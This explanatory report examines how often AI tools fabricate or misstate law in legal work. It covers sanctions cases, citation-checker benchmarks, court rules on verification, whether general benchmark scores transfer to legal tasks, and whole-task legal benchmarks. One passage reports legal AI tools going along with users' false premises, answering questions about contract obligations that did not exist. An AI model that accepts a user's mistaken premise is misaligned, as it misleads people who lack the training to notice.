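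Robinson had used Irys, an AI tool made for lawyers. She wrote that she had mistakenly thought it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check". The lead lawyer, Kenneth Katel, told the court that he had not known anyone had used AI, so he did not know that the citations needed special attention. The homeowner's lawyers found the errors.

Brinsa notes in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that Irys offers a citation checker, but that its documentation lists the checker as a separate function. It is unclear which features Robinson had available. The firm would have learned little about how Robinson was using Irys from a benchmark score with the checker turned on.

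According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in early sanctions cases repeatedly said that they had not known AI could fabricate information, or had thought the tool was equivalent to a database like Westlaw. People can also fail to check the output when a tool really is connected to Westlaw. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal case from October 2026 cited in Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

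Written policies and warnings can fail too. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one filed hallucinations anyway. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer filed a brief with false citations, then included more in the response to the court's order to explain why it should not impose sanctions.

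*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because skipping the check would leave them worse off. That may be true of most lawyers, but the exceptions may not show up in an average catch rate. Suppose nine in ten of the example firm's briefs come from lawyers who catch every error, and the rest from lawyers who check nothing. The average catch rate is still 90%, and the firm still files about 20 bad citations, but they are all in the 50 unchecked briefs, each of which has a one-in-three chance of containing at least one. This firm would gain more from making sure every brief gets checked than from asking its careful lawyers to check harder.

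### Checking citations with software

The most detailed test of automated citation checking is LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 legal excerpts that Liu and colleagues used to test their citation-checking agent. A thousand come from real appellate briefs, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are case descriptions written by language models. The researchers checked these by hand against Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct.

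The benchmark has five types of error:

- a citation that leads to no real case;
- a case name that does not match the citation;
- a pincite to the wrong page;
- a quotation with a word or two changed;
- a real case that does not support the stated point.

Liu and colleagues score the checkers on recall and precision. Recall is another name for sensitivity, the share of real errors that the checker flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. The F1 score combines the two:

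F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a brief has 8 errors and a checker raises 10 flags, 6 of them correct, the checker's recall is 75% (6 of 8), its precision is 60% (6 of 10) and its F1 is 67%. F1 is high only if both recall and precision are high.

Liu and colleagues published results for their GPT-5 agent in May 2026. In June they revised the results and added Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. The precision for May can be calculated from the recall and F1.

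| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent, May version | 82.8% | about 48% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5 agent, June version | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, June version | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

Pincites remained the weakest point, although the GPT-5 agent's recall on them rose from 18.2% in May to 52.8% in June. Both versions used the same model, so the score must depend a lot on how the researchers set up the test. In June the agent caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases.

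Some of the failures came from poor access to information. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in the free CourtListener database could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. The GPT-5 agent could also take at most 30 steps per excerpt, and running out of steps accounted for 36.7% of the missed errors that the researchers examined.

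### False alarms

A checker's precision would be much lower on ordinary briefs than on LePhantomCite, where about a quarter of the citations contain an error. When errors are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags, as with judge models. If 2% of citations were bad, a checker that caught 90% of them would have to wrongly flag less than about 1.8% of the sound ones for most of its flags to be right.

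Claude Code appears to have wrongly flagged roughly 6% of the sound citations, assuming each flag concerned a different citation. On the example firm's 10,000 citations, it would catch about 126 of the 200 bad ones and raise about 630 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 76% to about 17%. By the same rough calculation, the GPT-5 agent would catch 169 bad citations but raise about 3,900 false alarms.

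A checker with low precision can still be useful. Claude Code would raise an average of about one and a half flags per brief, which a lawyer could look into fairly quickly. Its low recall is more serious, because a firm that relied on it alone would file 74 bad citations.

Software is more promising as a second check. If lawyers catch 90% of the errors and the software catches 62.8% of those they miss, the number of bad citations filed falls from 20 to about 7. This assumes the software is as good at finding the errors lawyers miss as it is at finding errors in general, which is optimistic if both tend to miss misdescribed cases. The lawyers might also check less carefully because they expect the software to catch their mistakes. If their catch rate fell below about 73%, the firm would file more bad citations with the software than without it.

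How cautious a checker should be depends on how bad a wrong citation is compared with an unnecessary review. Demir had models read passages from court opinions and pick the holding for which the court had cited a case. In 31% of the items, none of the holdings was correct, and the model was supposed to say so. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding in 18.4% of the items. Accepting its answer only when a much cheaper model agreed cut this to 9.4% but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%.

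The second model therefore prevented 9.0 wrong citations per 100 items but caused 9.7 more unnecessary reviews. It is worth using if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, which is surely the case for court filings. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of the real ratio. If it is ten to one, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person.

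### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible, because any gain in efficiency brings a matching need for more checking. He reasons that AI tools have no grasp of whether a statement is true and that users cannot see how the tools reached it. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court and must stand behind everything they file, so they have to check all of the output.

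Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he does not think automated checkers remove the burden of checking, because they may have the same two flaws. The argument is strongest for core legal work such as research for court filings. For low-stakes tasks, checking takes little effort, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2026).

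Suppose a brief with 20 citations takes ten hours without AI, eight for research and drafting and two for checking. If AI cuts the eight hours to four, the firm saves time as long as checking takes less than six hours, or 18 minutes per citation. Confirming that a case exists takes much less than that, but reading a long judgment to see whether it supports the point could take more.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers have to check everything anyway, including memos by junior colleagues and drafts by partners. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes. This is a good objection because a lawyer who finds a case through ordinary research also has to read it. AI may move some of that reading from research to checking without adding to the total.

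Slaw also says that many litigators do not read the cases they cite. If so, proper checking would be new work for them, which supports Yuvaraj's argument. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience commented that it can take quite a while to establish that an invented case does not exist. Free lookup tools have made that quicker, but they don't reduce the time it takes to read real cases.

The strongest reply comes from trials that measured both time and quality. In the first randomized trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave some law students GPT-4 and graded all the students' work without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

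The gains in *AI-Powered Lawyering* were larger. In its trial of 127 students, both Vincent AI and o1-preview substantially improved quality in four of the six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Productivity rose in five of the six, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. These gains are evidence against the idea that the value of AI is negligible. But the students had no client or judge to answer to, so they may have checked the output less than a lawyer who has to sign a brief.

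The law firm Ashurst said that AI halved drafting time in its own trial, which ran for about five months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says*. If drafting is only part of the job, halving it saves less than half of the total time.

Yuvaraj is probably right that checking offsets much of the gain in court work, but too pessimistic about legal work as a whole. Users also seem to find checking a burden. In a survey described in LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), 35% said easier verification would do most to increase their use of AI, while 21% chose better accuracy. Only 6% required 100% accuracy before using a tool, and 55% were comfortable with less than 90%.

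Lawyers' skill at checking AI output might also change over time. Daniel Schwarcz, who worked on both student trials, said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he had always seen cognitive decline as the biggest risk of legal AI. If relying on AI makes lawyers worse at legal reasoning, a catch rate measured today will overstate how well review works in a few years.

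### What do the rules require?

American rules tell lawyers to check AI output, but the main ones do not set an acceptable error rate. The American Bar Association's 2024 Formal Opinion 512 says lawyers should reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. As Williams explains, the opinion allows less checking when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". It does not say how large the test must be or how many errors the tool may make.

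The New York courts' policy on AI in filings, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. It includes a model rule, which judges may adopt, that requires anyone who uses AI, including people without lawyers, to review the filing carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. A separate policy for New York judges and court staff says that general-purpose AI tools are not suitable for legal writing and research.

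Other states are taking similar steps. California requires its courts to adopt policies on AI that address hallucinations. Demir reports that, as of October 2026, the State Bar of California had proposed but not yet adopted a rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. In June, the Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone signing a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

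The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses accuracy but sets no numerical minimum. It classifies AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, but generally not a law firm's own research tools. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state the level and the metrics in the instructions. The Act also requires human oversight and warns about people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them.

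Some guidance assumes that error rates are available. Williams quotes training that tells New York lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate and whether people consider that rate acceptable. In a report, the state bar association advises legal aid organizations to track their own error rates, but it has also acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Williams concludes that the legal system has replaced evidence with procedures such as training, checklists and human review.

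Courts accept error rates in one area, the search for relevant documents in the huge collections exchanged in lawsuits. For more than a decade, they have allowed lawyers to use software for this search based on its measured recall and precision. Williams argues that AI-written briefs are different because each one is unique, and because a single fabricated citation is not comparable to missing 5% of the relevant documents. That is a good reason for judges not to accept a low average error rate as an excuse for a false citation. But a firm that files 500 briefs a year still needs the average to decide how much checking to pay for.

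## How far do general benchmark scores carry over to legal work?

Scores on general benchmarks such as SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience are fairly good for identifying models that will be weak at legal work, but much worse for ranking strong ones. They don't show how often a model will make errors in legal work, so a firm that has not measured its own tool's error rate cannot use a general score in its place.

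### The case for transfer

Legal work needs some of the same skills that general benchmarks test. A model that has learned to decline football questions it can't answer reliably should be more likely to do the same with questions about court judgments, and one that interprets search results accurately should misinterpret fewer statutes.

Better general models have also done better on legal tests. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked models from 2023 more than 800,000 legal questions with checkable answers. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69% and Llama 2 88%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*.

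General models can beat models trained for law. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal tasks, reports that the leading general models outscored most legal models, although LegalOne-8B, a small legal model, outscored several general ones. In the Vals study, ChatGPT with web search was as accurate as the products built for lawyers.

Web search helps on both general and specialised questions, but by very different amounts. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong. They built a harder test of 950 conversations on law, medicine, research and coding, in which a second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions. Most of the legal conversations open with questions from the Stanford test.

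The best system on the harder test, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. These are averages over the four fields, and the model is now a year old. Search roughly halved the rate, as we would expect if general benchmark results carry over to legal work. But a buyer who had seen only the SimpleQA results would not have expected a rate close to 30%.

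### Correlations between exam scores and casework

A more direct check is whether the models that do well on one kind of work also do well on another. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models this way. One part of the benchmark has 861 law exam questions from the United States, China, Britain and Australia. The other has 276 prompts based on real Chinese judgments. Each prompt gives the facts, and the model must argue for or against the court's treatment of an issue without using search or seeing which authorities the court cited.

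The exam and case scores had a correlation of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.93. Even with a correlation this high, an exam score predicts a model's case score only to within about 13 points either way on a scale of 0 to 100.

Much of the correlation also comes from the weakest models. Leaving out Llama 3.1 8B, which came last on both parts, lowers it to 0.72. Among the 14 models with the best exam scores, the kind a firm would normally choose from, it is only about 0.25. For example, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 both scored 74.4 on the exams, but Grok 4.5 scored ten points higher on the cases. Its largest gain was in choosing relevant authorities.

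Bad grading may explain some of this apparent failure to transfer. The judge was a version of GPT-5.5. Its grades for individual case answers correlated at only 0.31 with those of two practising lawyers, while its exam grades correlated at 0.91 with human grades. It gave the highest case score, 92.8, to GPT-5.5 High, a related model. The lawyers, who marked answers to ten of the prompts, gave that model 77.9 and ranked eight others above it. When humans grade both parts, the correlation between exam and case scores across all 28 models is about 0.70, though this is based on a much smaller sample of answers.

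*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives another reason for caution about exams: a model can reach the right legal answer through invalid reasoning. That matters less for a multiple-choice question than for a brief, which is mostly reasoning.

### Correlations between general and legal scores

Law exams are closer to legal work than general benchmarks are. Han and colleagues also compared case scores with scores on C-Eval, a Chinese test covering many school and university subjects. The correlation was 0.81 across 14 models, but it depended on a single weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, and fell to −0.52 when they removed it. With only 13 models left, −0.52 is compatible with no relationship, so it is not evidence that better general models are worse at law. The correlation for the Chinese law exam fell less, from 0.83 to 0.62. Han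 and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because the models with public C-Eval scores were not always exactly the versions they had tested.

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared scores on a legal task with scores on three well-known tests of reasoning: GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The legal task was to identify which provisions, and which version of them, governed a Chinese civil dispute. Scores on the three general tests correlated with one another at 0.83 or higher, but with scores on the legal task at only 0.15 to 0.19.

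Those low correlations come from 10 to 13 set-ups, several of which were the same model with its reasoning turned on or off. The plausible range around the correlation of 0.15 is roughly −0.4 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be moderate. C-Eval and the three reasoning tests measure knowledge and reasoning rather than hallucination, so they are only indirect evidence about whether SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience scores carry over to legal work.

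Even within law, skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another. *CLaw* (2025) found that models that recalled Chinese statutes accurately usually got better ratings for legal reasoning, but Doubao-1.5-Pro, which had strong recall, was rated lower than models with weaker recall. *LexGenius* (2025) reports low correlations between most of the legal abilities it tested, though it used only 12 models, many of them small. In the Luxembourg study, the top-ranked system changed when the systems were given new questions about the same two laws.

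### The right answer depends on the place

SimpleQA only includes questions with a single, unchanging answer. That excludes a question such as "How long can a landlord keep a deposit?", because the answer varies by jurisdiction and may change next year. A model can therefore do very well on SimpleQA without being able to work out which jurisdiction's law applies.

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' performance on legal questions depends on location. They turned 100 Reddit posts asking for legal advice into short scenarios that could happen anywhere, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They then set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and asked three models from late 2024 to identify and summarise a law that applied. Using the same problems for each city made the comparison fairer than testing the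 models on each city's statutes, which differ in number and subject.

Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the models' summaries. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, according to LLRX. With 300 answers per city, the 16-point gap between Los Angeles and Sydney is unlikely to be due to chance. LLRX suggests that the models had seen more text about major jurisdictions, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

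The rates count minor errors as well as serious ones. One answer correctly said that a Californian landlord must return a deposit within 21 days, but cited the subsection just before the right one. A much worse answer was about what happens to a criminal case in Sydney if the defendant flees. The model cited a real provision, but one that lets offenders challenge the loss of their parole.

Curran and colleagues asked every question ten times and graded the most common answer. Answers that came up in nearly every attempt were much less likely to be hallucinated than those that came up in only a few. A firm could use the same method to find the jurisdictions where its tool's answers vary most, although a model can repeat a mistake consistently.

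### The right answer depends on the date

A model's knowledge can be out of date. In an administrative law exam, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's knowledge cutoff. A good search tool can fix this kind of error.

Search helps less when the old law still governs. Courts usually apply the law in force when the relevant events happened. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021, so a court ruling in 2023 on a guarantee given in 2016 may have to apply the earlier statute. Huang and colleagues built their benchmark from 51,956 judgments, half decided under the Civil Code and half under earlier law. They scored each answer by the overlap between the provisions the model chose and those the court cited.

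All nine models in the main test scored above 70% on samples of the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law cases. Most of the errors came from applying the Civil Code where the court had applied an earlier statute. Yet when shown the text of a provision, the models could identify whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute at least 88% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the rules for choosing between versions.

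A short reminder to think about timing and retroactivity, which did not tell the models what the rules were, raised the old-law score of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mode from 9% to 39%. It also raised the correlations with the general reasoning tests to between 0.47 and 0.70. General reasoning ability seems to help with this task, but only after someone has told the model what to reason about. A legal product with such reminders in its instructions could therefore outperform a chatbot that runs on a better model.

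Newer models still do much worse on old-law cases than on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41% on old-law cases at its best setting and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32%, while both scored around 70% on new-law cases. Giving them more time to reason did not reliably help, and Sol did worse at maximum effort than at low effort.

### Little-known cases

When a model answers without looking anything up, its information about a case comes mainly from what people have written about it. Thousands of articles and later judgments discuss a famous Supreme Court decision, but a routine trial court ruling may appear in the training data only once. Kalai and colleagues expect even a well-trained model to make errors about facts that appear only once.

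The models that Dahl and colleagues tested fit this pattern. They hallucinated least about the US Supreme Court and most about the federal district courts, where cases begin, according to LLRX. Their knowledge of the federal appeals courts also varied by region. The models date from 2023, so the overall rates are out of date, but people still write more about some courts than others.

The ChatGPT experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that legal accuracy may not rise with general accuracy. The fabrication rate on their drafting prompts was 1.23% for mid-2024 GPT-4o but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, and the increase since the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). Yet general accuracy was improving during this period. In OpenAI's tests with web browsing, GPT-5 made far fewer errors than o3.

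The obscurity of the cited cases does not explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than the GPT-4o models, which cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest fabrication rate. The typical case cited by one GPT-4o model had only 105 later citations, compared with more than 500 for GPT-3.5.

The models in the experiment probably answered from memory, without a search tool, which could explain part of the contrast with OpenAI's figures. Liu and colleagues mention no search tool, and they use OpenAI's names for the versions sold to developers, which search the web only if the developer adds that feature. Someone using the ChatGPT website with search turned on might have seen fewer invented cases.

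Later models may do better. In the *LegalScope* tests, GPT-5.5 High scored 86 out of 100 for the relevance of the authorities it chose without search, the highest score among the 28 models. That is encouraging, but a related model gave the score, and a relevance score cannot be converted into a fabrication rate.

### Claim, authority and context

Maksym Taranukhin and Vered Shwartz of the University of British Columbia have proposed a definition of legal hallucination that takes all these complications into account. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should check whether each important claim has a legal warrant. Warrant is a relation between three things: the claim, the authority offered for it, and the context, which includes the place, the court, the date and the stage of the case. A claim has a warrant if the authority:

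- exists;
- supports the claim;
- applies in that context;
- is current on the relevant date;
- has the legal force that the answer gives it.

The paper's main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and does give 30 days to appeal, but the next provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking that the citation exists and that the cited text contains the 30-day rule would not catch the error. The same answer would have been right if the opponent had been a private company.

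A single answer can fail in several of the eight ways that Taranukhin and Shwartz distinguish:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The source or quotation is not real | An invented case |
| Attribution | A real source does not support the claim | A case on attorney misconduct cited for a point about bankruptcy |
| Authority status | The answer overstates a source's legal force | A dissenting opinion presented as binding law |
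| Jurisdiction | The law comes from the wrong place or court | A Californian trial order cited as binding in British Columbia |
| Temporality | The rule was not in force on the relevant date | An abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, since overruled |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case | The standard for a trial applied to an appeal |
| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts the user's mistake | Reasons for a dissent that the judge never wrote |
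| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident without enough law or facts | A filing deadline given to a tenant who has not said where they live |

A general test of faithfulness can miss errors about which parts of a document carry legal authority. A court often publishes the majority's opinion and a dissent in one document. The test would accept a statement that appears in either, although a dissent does not decide the case.

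The evidence on false premises is more mixed. GPT-4 handled them well in the Stanford test, while the Luxembourg systems did poorly on some sets but not others. LLRX describes a 2025 test by Anna Guo in which users asked about contract obligations that did not exist, and most of the tools answered as if they did. People without legal training are probably more likely to ask such questions and less likely to notice when the answer repeats their mistake.

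Taranukhin and Shwartz grade the response as well as the claims. Depending on the authority available, the right response may be to answer, give a narrower answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a mistake or abstain. They would also give more weight to claims that could do more harm:

risk-weighted error = total weight of the unwarranted claims / total weight of all the claims

Suppose an answer contains nine background claims, each with a weight of 1, and an appeal deadline with a weight of 10. If only the deadline is wrong, the ordinary error rate is 10%, but the risk-weighted error rate is 10/19, or 53%. Choosing the weights requires judgment, so Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to set them beforehand and report how much the results depend on them.

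### The pilot and its limits

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their labels on 18 short outputs they wrote by hand. Each of six questions had one answer that gave the usual rule, one that refused to help, and one that said as much as the legal authorities supported. This pilot tests whether the labels can separate different kinds of failure, but it provides no evidence about how often any deployed system fails.

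All 18 outputs passed the checks for real and relevant sources, so a benchmark that counted only fake citations would have given them all full marks. But five of the six usual-rule answers contained an unwarranted claim. The exception was the appeal against a private company, where 30 days was correct. The six refusals made no unwarranted claims but failed on response because a useful answer was available.

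Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the outputs to produce such differences, so the results are not surprising. We do not yet know how often warrant labels would change the ranking of real systems, or how well independent lawyers would agree on the labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their proposal would be less urgent if the rankings rarely changed. As a next step, they suggest putting 20 to 50 questions to several public systems and having two people label each answer.

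They expect critics to object that the law is too contested for reliable labels and that checking every claim costs too much. To handle contested law, they propose adding a label for unsettled questions and giving a system credit for recognising them. They estimate that a benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, which a research group or a large firm could afford. But it would cover only a narrow area of law, and lawyers would have to repeat much of the grading for each new system.

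### Using a general score

A law firm can reasonably use general scores to shortlist models. A model that does badly on general tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning is unlikely to be good at legal research, so the firm loses very little by rejecting it. The firm should choose scores that match the product's design, such as faithfulness to documents for a tool that summarises contracts.

A lead of a few points at the top of a general leaderboard is a poor reason to choose one shortlisted model over another. A firm also cannot use a general error rate to estimate how many bad citations it will file, because the benchmark questions are hard for different reasons than legal work is. The same caution applies to scores from narrow legal tests, such as Paxton AI's 94% on questions that mostly tested factual recall.

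A small set of paired questions is more useful to the firm, a method Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend to benchmark builders. The firm takes a question from its own work and changes one fact that alters the answer, such as the state, the contract date or the opposing party. If a tool gives 30 days to appeal against both the private company and the Department of Veterans Affairs, one of those answers is wrong, however well the tool's model scores on SimpleQA.

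## What do tests of whole legal tasks show that single-question tests miss?

Tests of whole tasks show that AI systems often leave out something a lawyer would need, even when most of what they write is right. By November 2026, the best systems met every requirement on about 56% of the research questions in one benchmark and 27% of the assignments in another. Most of the tests described so far would not count an omission as a hallucination.

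### From client facts to memo

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) includes a public sample question about a Virginia haulage company. The company chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company bought them and leased them to the haulage company for 60 months. Before signing, the haulage company received a copy of the purchase contract, which contained the manufacturer's two-year warranty. The compressors failed after four months, and the manufacturer then went bankrupt. The haulage company has stopped paying rent and wants to know whether that is allowed and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects.

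An AI-written memo on the same page answers no to both questions. An agent has to take several steps to produce such a memo, and it can go wrong at any of them:

- A wrong search could lead it to the law of sales. The right statute is Virginia's version of Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers leases.
- A misread source could reverse the second answer. The implied warranty of merchantability (that goods are of ordinary quality) applies "Except in a finance lease", and an agent that overlooked those words would make the finance company liable.
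- A fact lost between steps could remove the basis for both answers. This lease qualifies as a finance lease partly because the haulage company received the purchase contract before signing.
- An omitted exception could mislead the client. The rule that the lessee must keep paying does not cover consumer leases, and it does not protect a lessor who obtained the lease by fraud.
- A stale rule could creep in if the agent relied on its memory, or on an old web page, and the legislature had since amended the statute.

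A single question about the warranty would test only the reading step. In the full task, each step depends on the ones before it, so a memo can read smoothly even if the agent started from the wrong statute. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) gives this as a reason for Thomson Reuters to check an agent's record of citations as well as its final text.

### Why omissions escape hallucination scores

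A claim-level hallucination rate counts only the claims a system makes, so omissions don't affect it. Suppose the trailer memo contained 30 true, well-supported claims but did not tell the haulage company to file a claim in the manufacturer's bankruptcy. The memo's hallucination rate would be zero, but the company could lose whatever its warranty was still worth.

Answer-level rates often miss omissions too. In the Stanford test, for example, a partial answer could pass the correctness check. Scores that reward longer answers don't solve the problem, because they count supported claims whether or not the client needs them.

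While Thomson Reuters was developing its CoCounsel product, its legal editors noticed that a new feature's output left out several key definitions, along with requests about interstate commerce and other parties to the lawsuit (Thomson Reuters, 2025). The company says nobody would have flagged these problems without the editors' review, because they were not technical errors.

To detect omissions, a tester needs a rubric, which is an expert's list of criteria that a complete answer must meet. But a false statement doesn't lower the score if no criterion covers it. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer, while the lawyers' reference answers averaged 536. Much of the extra text in such long answers was background that the question didn't require, so an error there could easily leave the score unchanged. A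 buyer therefore needs both rubric-based tests and tests that check for false statements.

### LexAgentHallu

In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in an agent's whole run, including its searches and intermediate reasoning. The team, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, assembled 3,414 items on Chinese law from existing benchmarks and recent professional exams, and defined 27 types of error. Nineteen are about the law or the facts, such as citing Article 1300 of a Civil Code that has only 1,260 articles, or giving 10 days for an appeal when the law allows 15. The other eight are about the agent's process, such as reading only the first of five statutes that a search returned.

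Their definition of hallucination is broader than most. It includes leaving out a material fact, or an exception that would decide the outcome.

The team tested 18 agents. Fifteen combined one of five general models with one of three frameworks (software that controls when the model plans, searches and checks). The other three were different sizes of a specialised legal model. The share of runs with at least one hallucination ranged from 89.0% for the best agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a framework called ReAct, to 98.7% for the worst.

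Zhou and colleagues gave each closed question, such as a multiple-choice item, to six other models four times each, and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. They chose the open-ended items differently, but closed questions make up 55% of the benchmark, so these error rates don't measure how often models err in ordinary use.

The grading may also inflate the figure. A judge model agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of decisions about individual errors, and it made many such decisions for each run. If it had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of 20 sound items, a run with no errors would have a 64% chance of at least one flag. The overall agreement rate doesn't show how many of the judge's mistakes were false alarms.

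On average, 68% of the runs in which agents answered a closed question correctly contained at least one substantive legal error in the reasoning, and 37% contained a process error. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which are likely more common on questions this hard. The judge also read intermediate reasoning that a user might never see. But a lawyer who copies the reasoning into a brief needs it to be right, and a test that grades only the final answer gives little assurance that it is.

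Longer tasks had more errors. Nearly all case-analysis runs contained a substantive error, compared with 82% of runs on legal-knowledge questions. Related errors also clustered, as in the Luxembourg study of legal RAG systems. For example, wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal occurred together 2.8 times as often as they would by chance.

The choice of framework affected process errors more than substantive legal errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made process errors in 46% of runs with LawThinker, a framework that has a separate stage for verifying authorities, and in 67% of runs with a framework that wrote a plan first. It made substantive legal errors in about 90% of runs with either framework.

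### Four tests of finished work

Four other benchmarks grade finished legal work: Vals AI's Legal Research Bench, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, Thomson Reuters' CoCoBench, and PLawBench, which Alibaba and several universities built. Harvey is a legal AI company worth $11 billion, according to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Grading rule | Latest best result |
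|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench | 413 research questions on US law | Every criterion met and every cited link valid | Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.8% of 208 test questions (5 November 2026) |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 1,250 assignments based on client files, plus 120 private ones | Every criterion met | Gemini 4 Argon passed 27.1% of the private tasks (19 November 2026) |
| PLawBench | 850 consultations, case analyses and drafting tasks in Chinese law | Partial credit | GPT-5.2 earned 69.7% of the points (January 2026) |
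| CoCoBench | Hundreds of tasks written by lawyers | Automated checks and review by lawyers | Reviewers preferred CoCounsel Legal to the expert's answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks (August 2026) |

Fifteen lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions for Legal Research Bench, spending about four hours on each. The agents can search the web and case law for up to three hours per question. Carbon passed the most test questions, 116, but the next three models passed 115 each. Progress has been fast. The best of the 13 models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, all released between February and June 2026, passed 42.9% of the full set.

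The agents had particular trouble with questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents. All 13 models did worse on these questions, passing 20.4% of them on average, compared with 29.9% of the rest. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average, perhaps because the agents could search and the benchmark gives an answer date where the law may change. Pass rates also varied by field of law, averaging 49% for health law and 16% for family law on the November leaderboard.

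Harvey's tasks resemble a partner's instructions to an associate. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one about the $458 million sale of a fictional software company. The agent gets a short instruction and a folder of documents, including eight material contracts, and must write a memo on the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues planted in the documents. One criterion is whether the memo points out that a licence would stop being exclusive after the sale.

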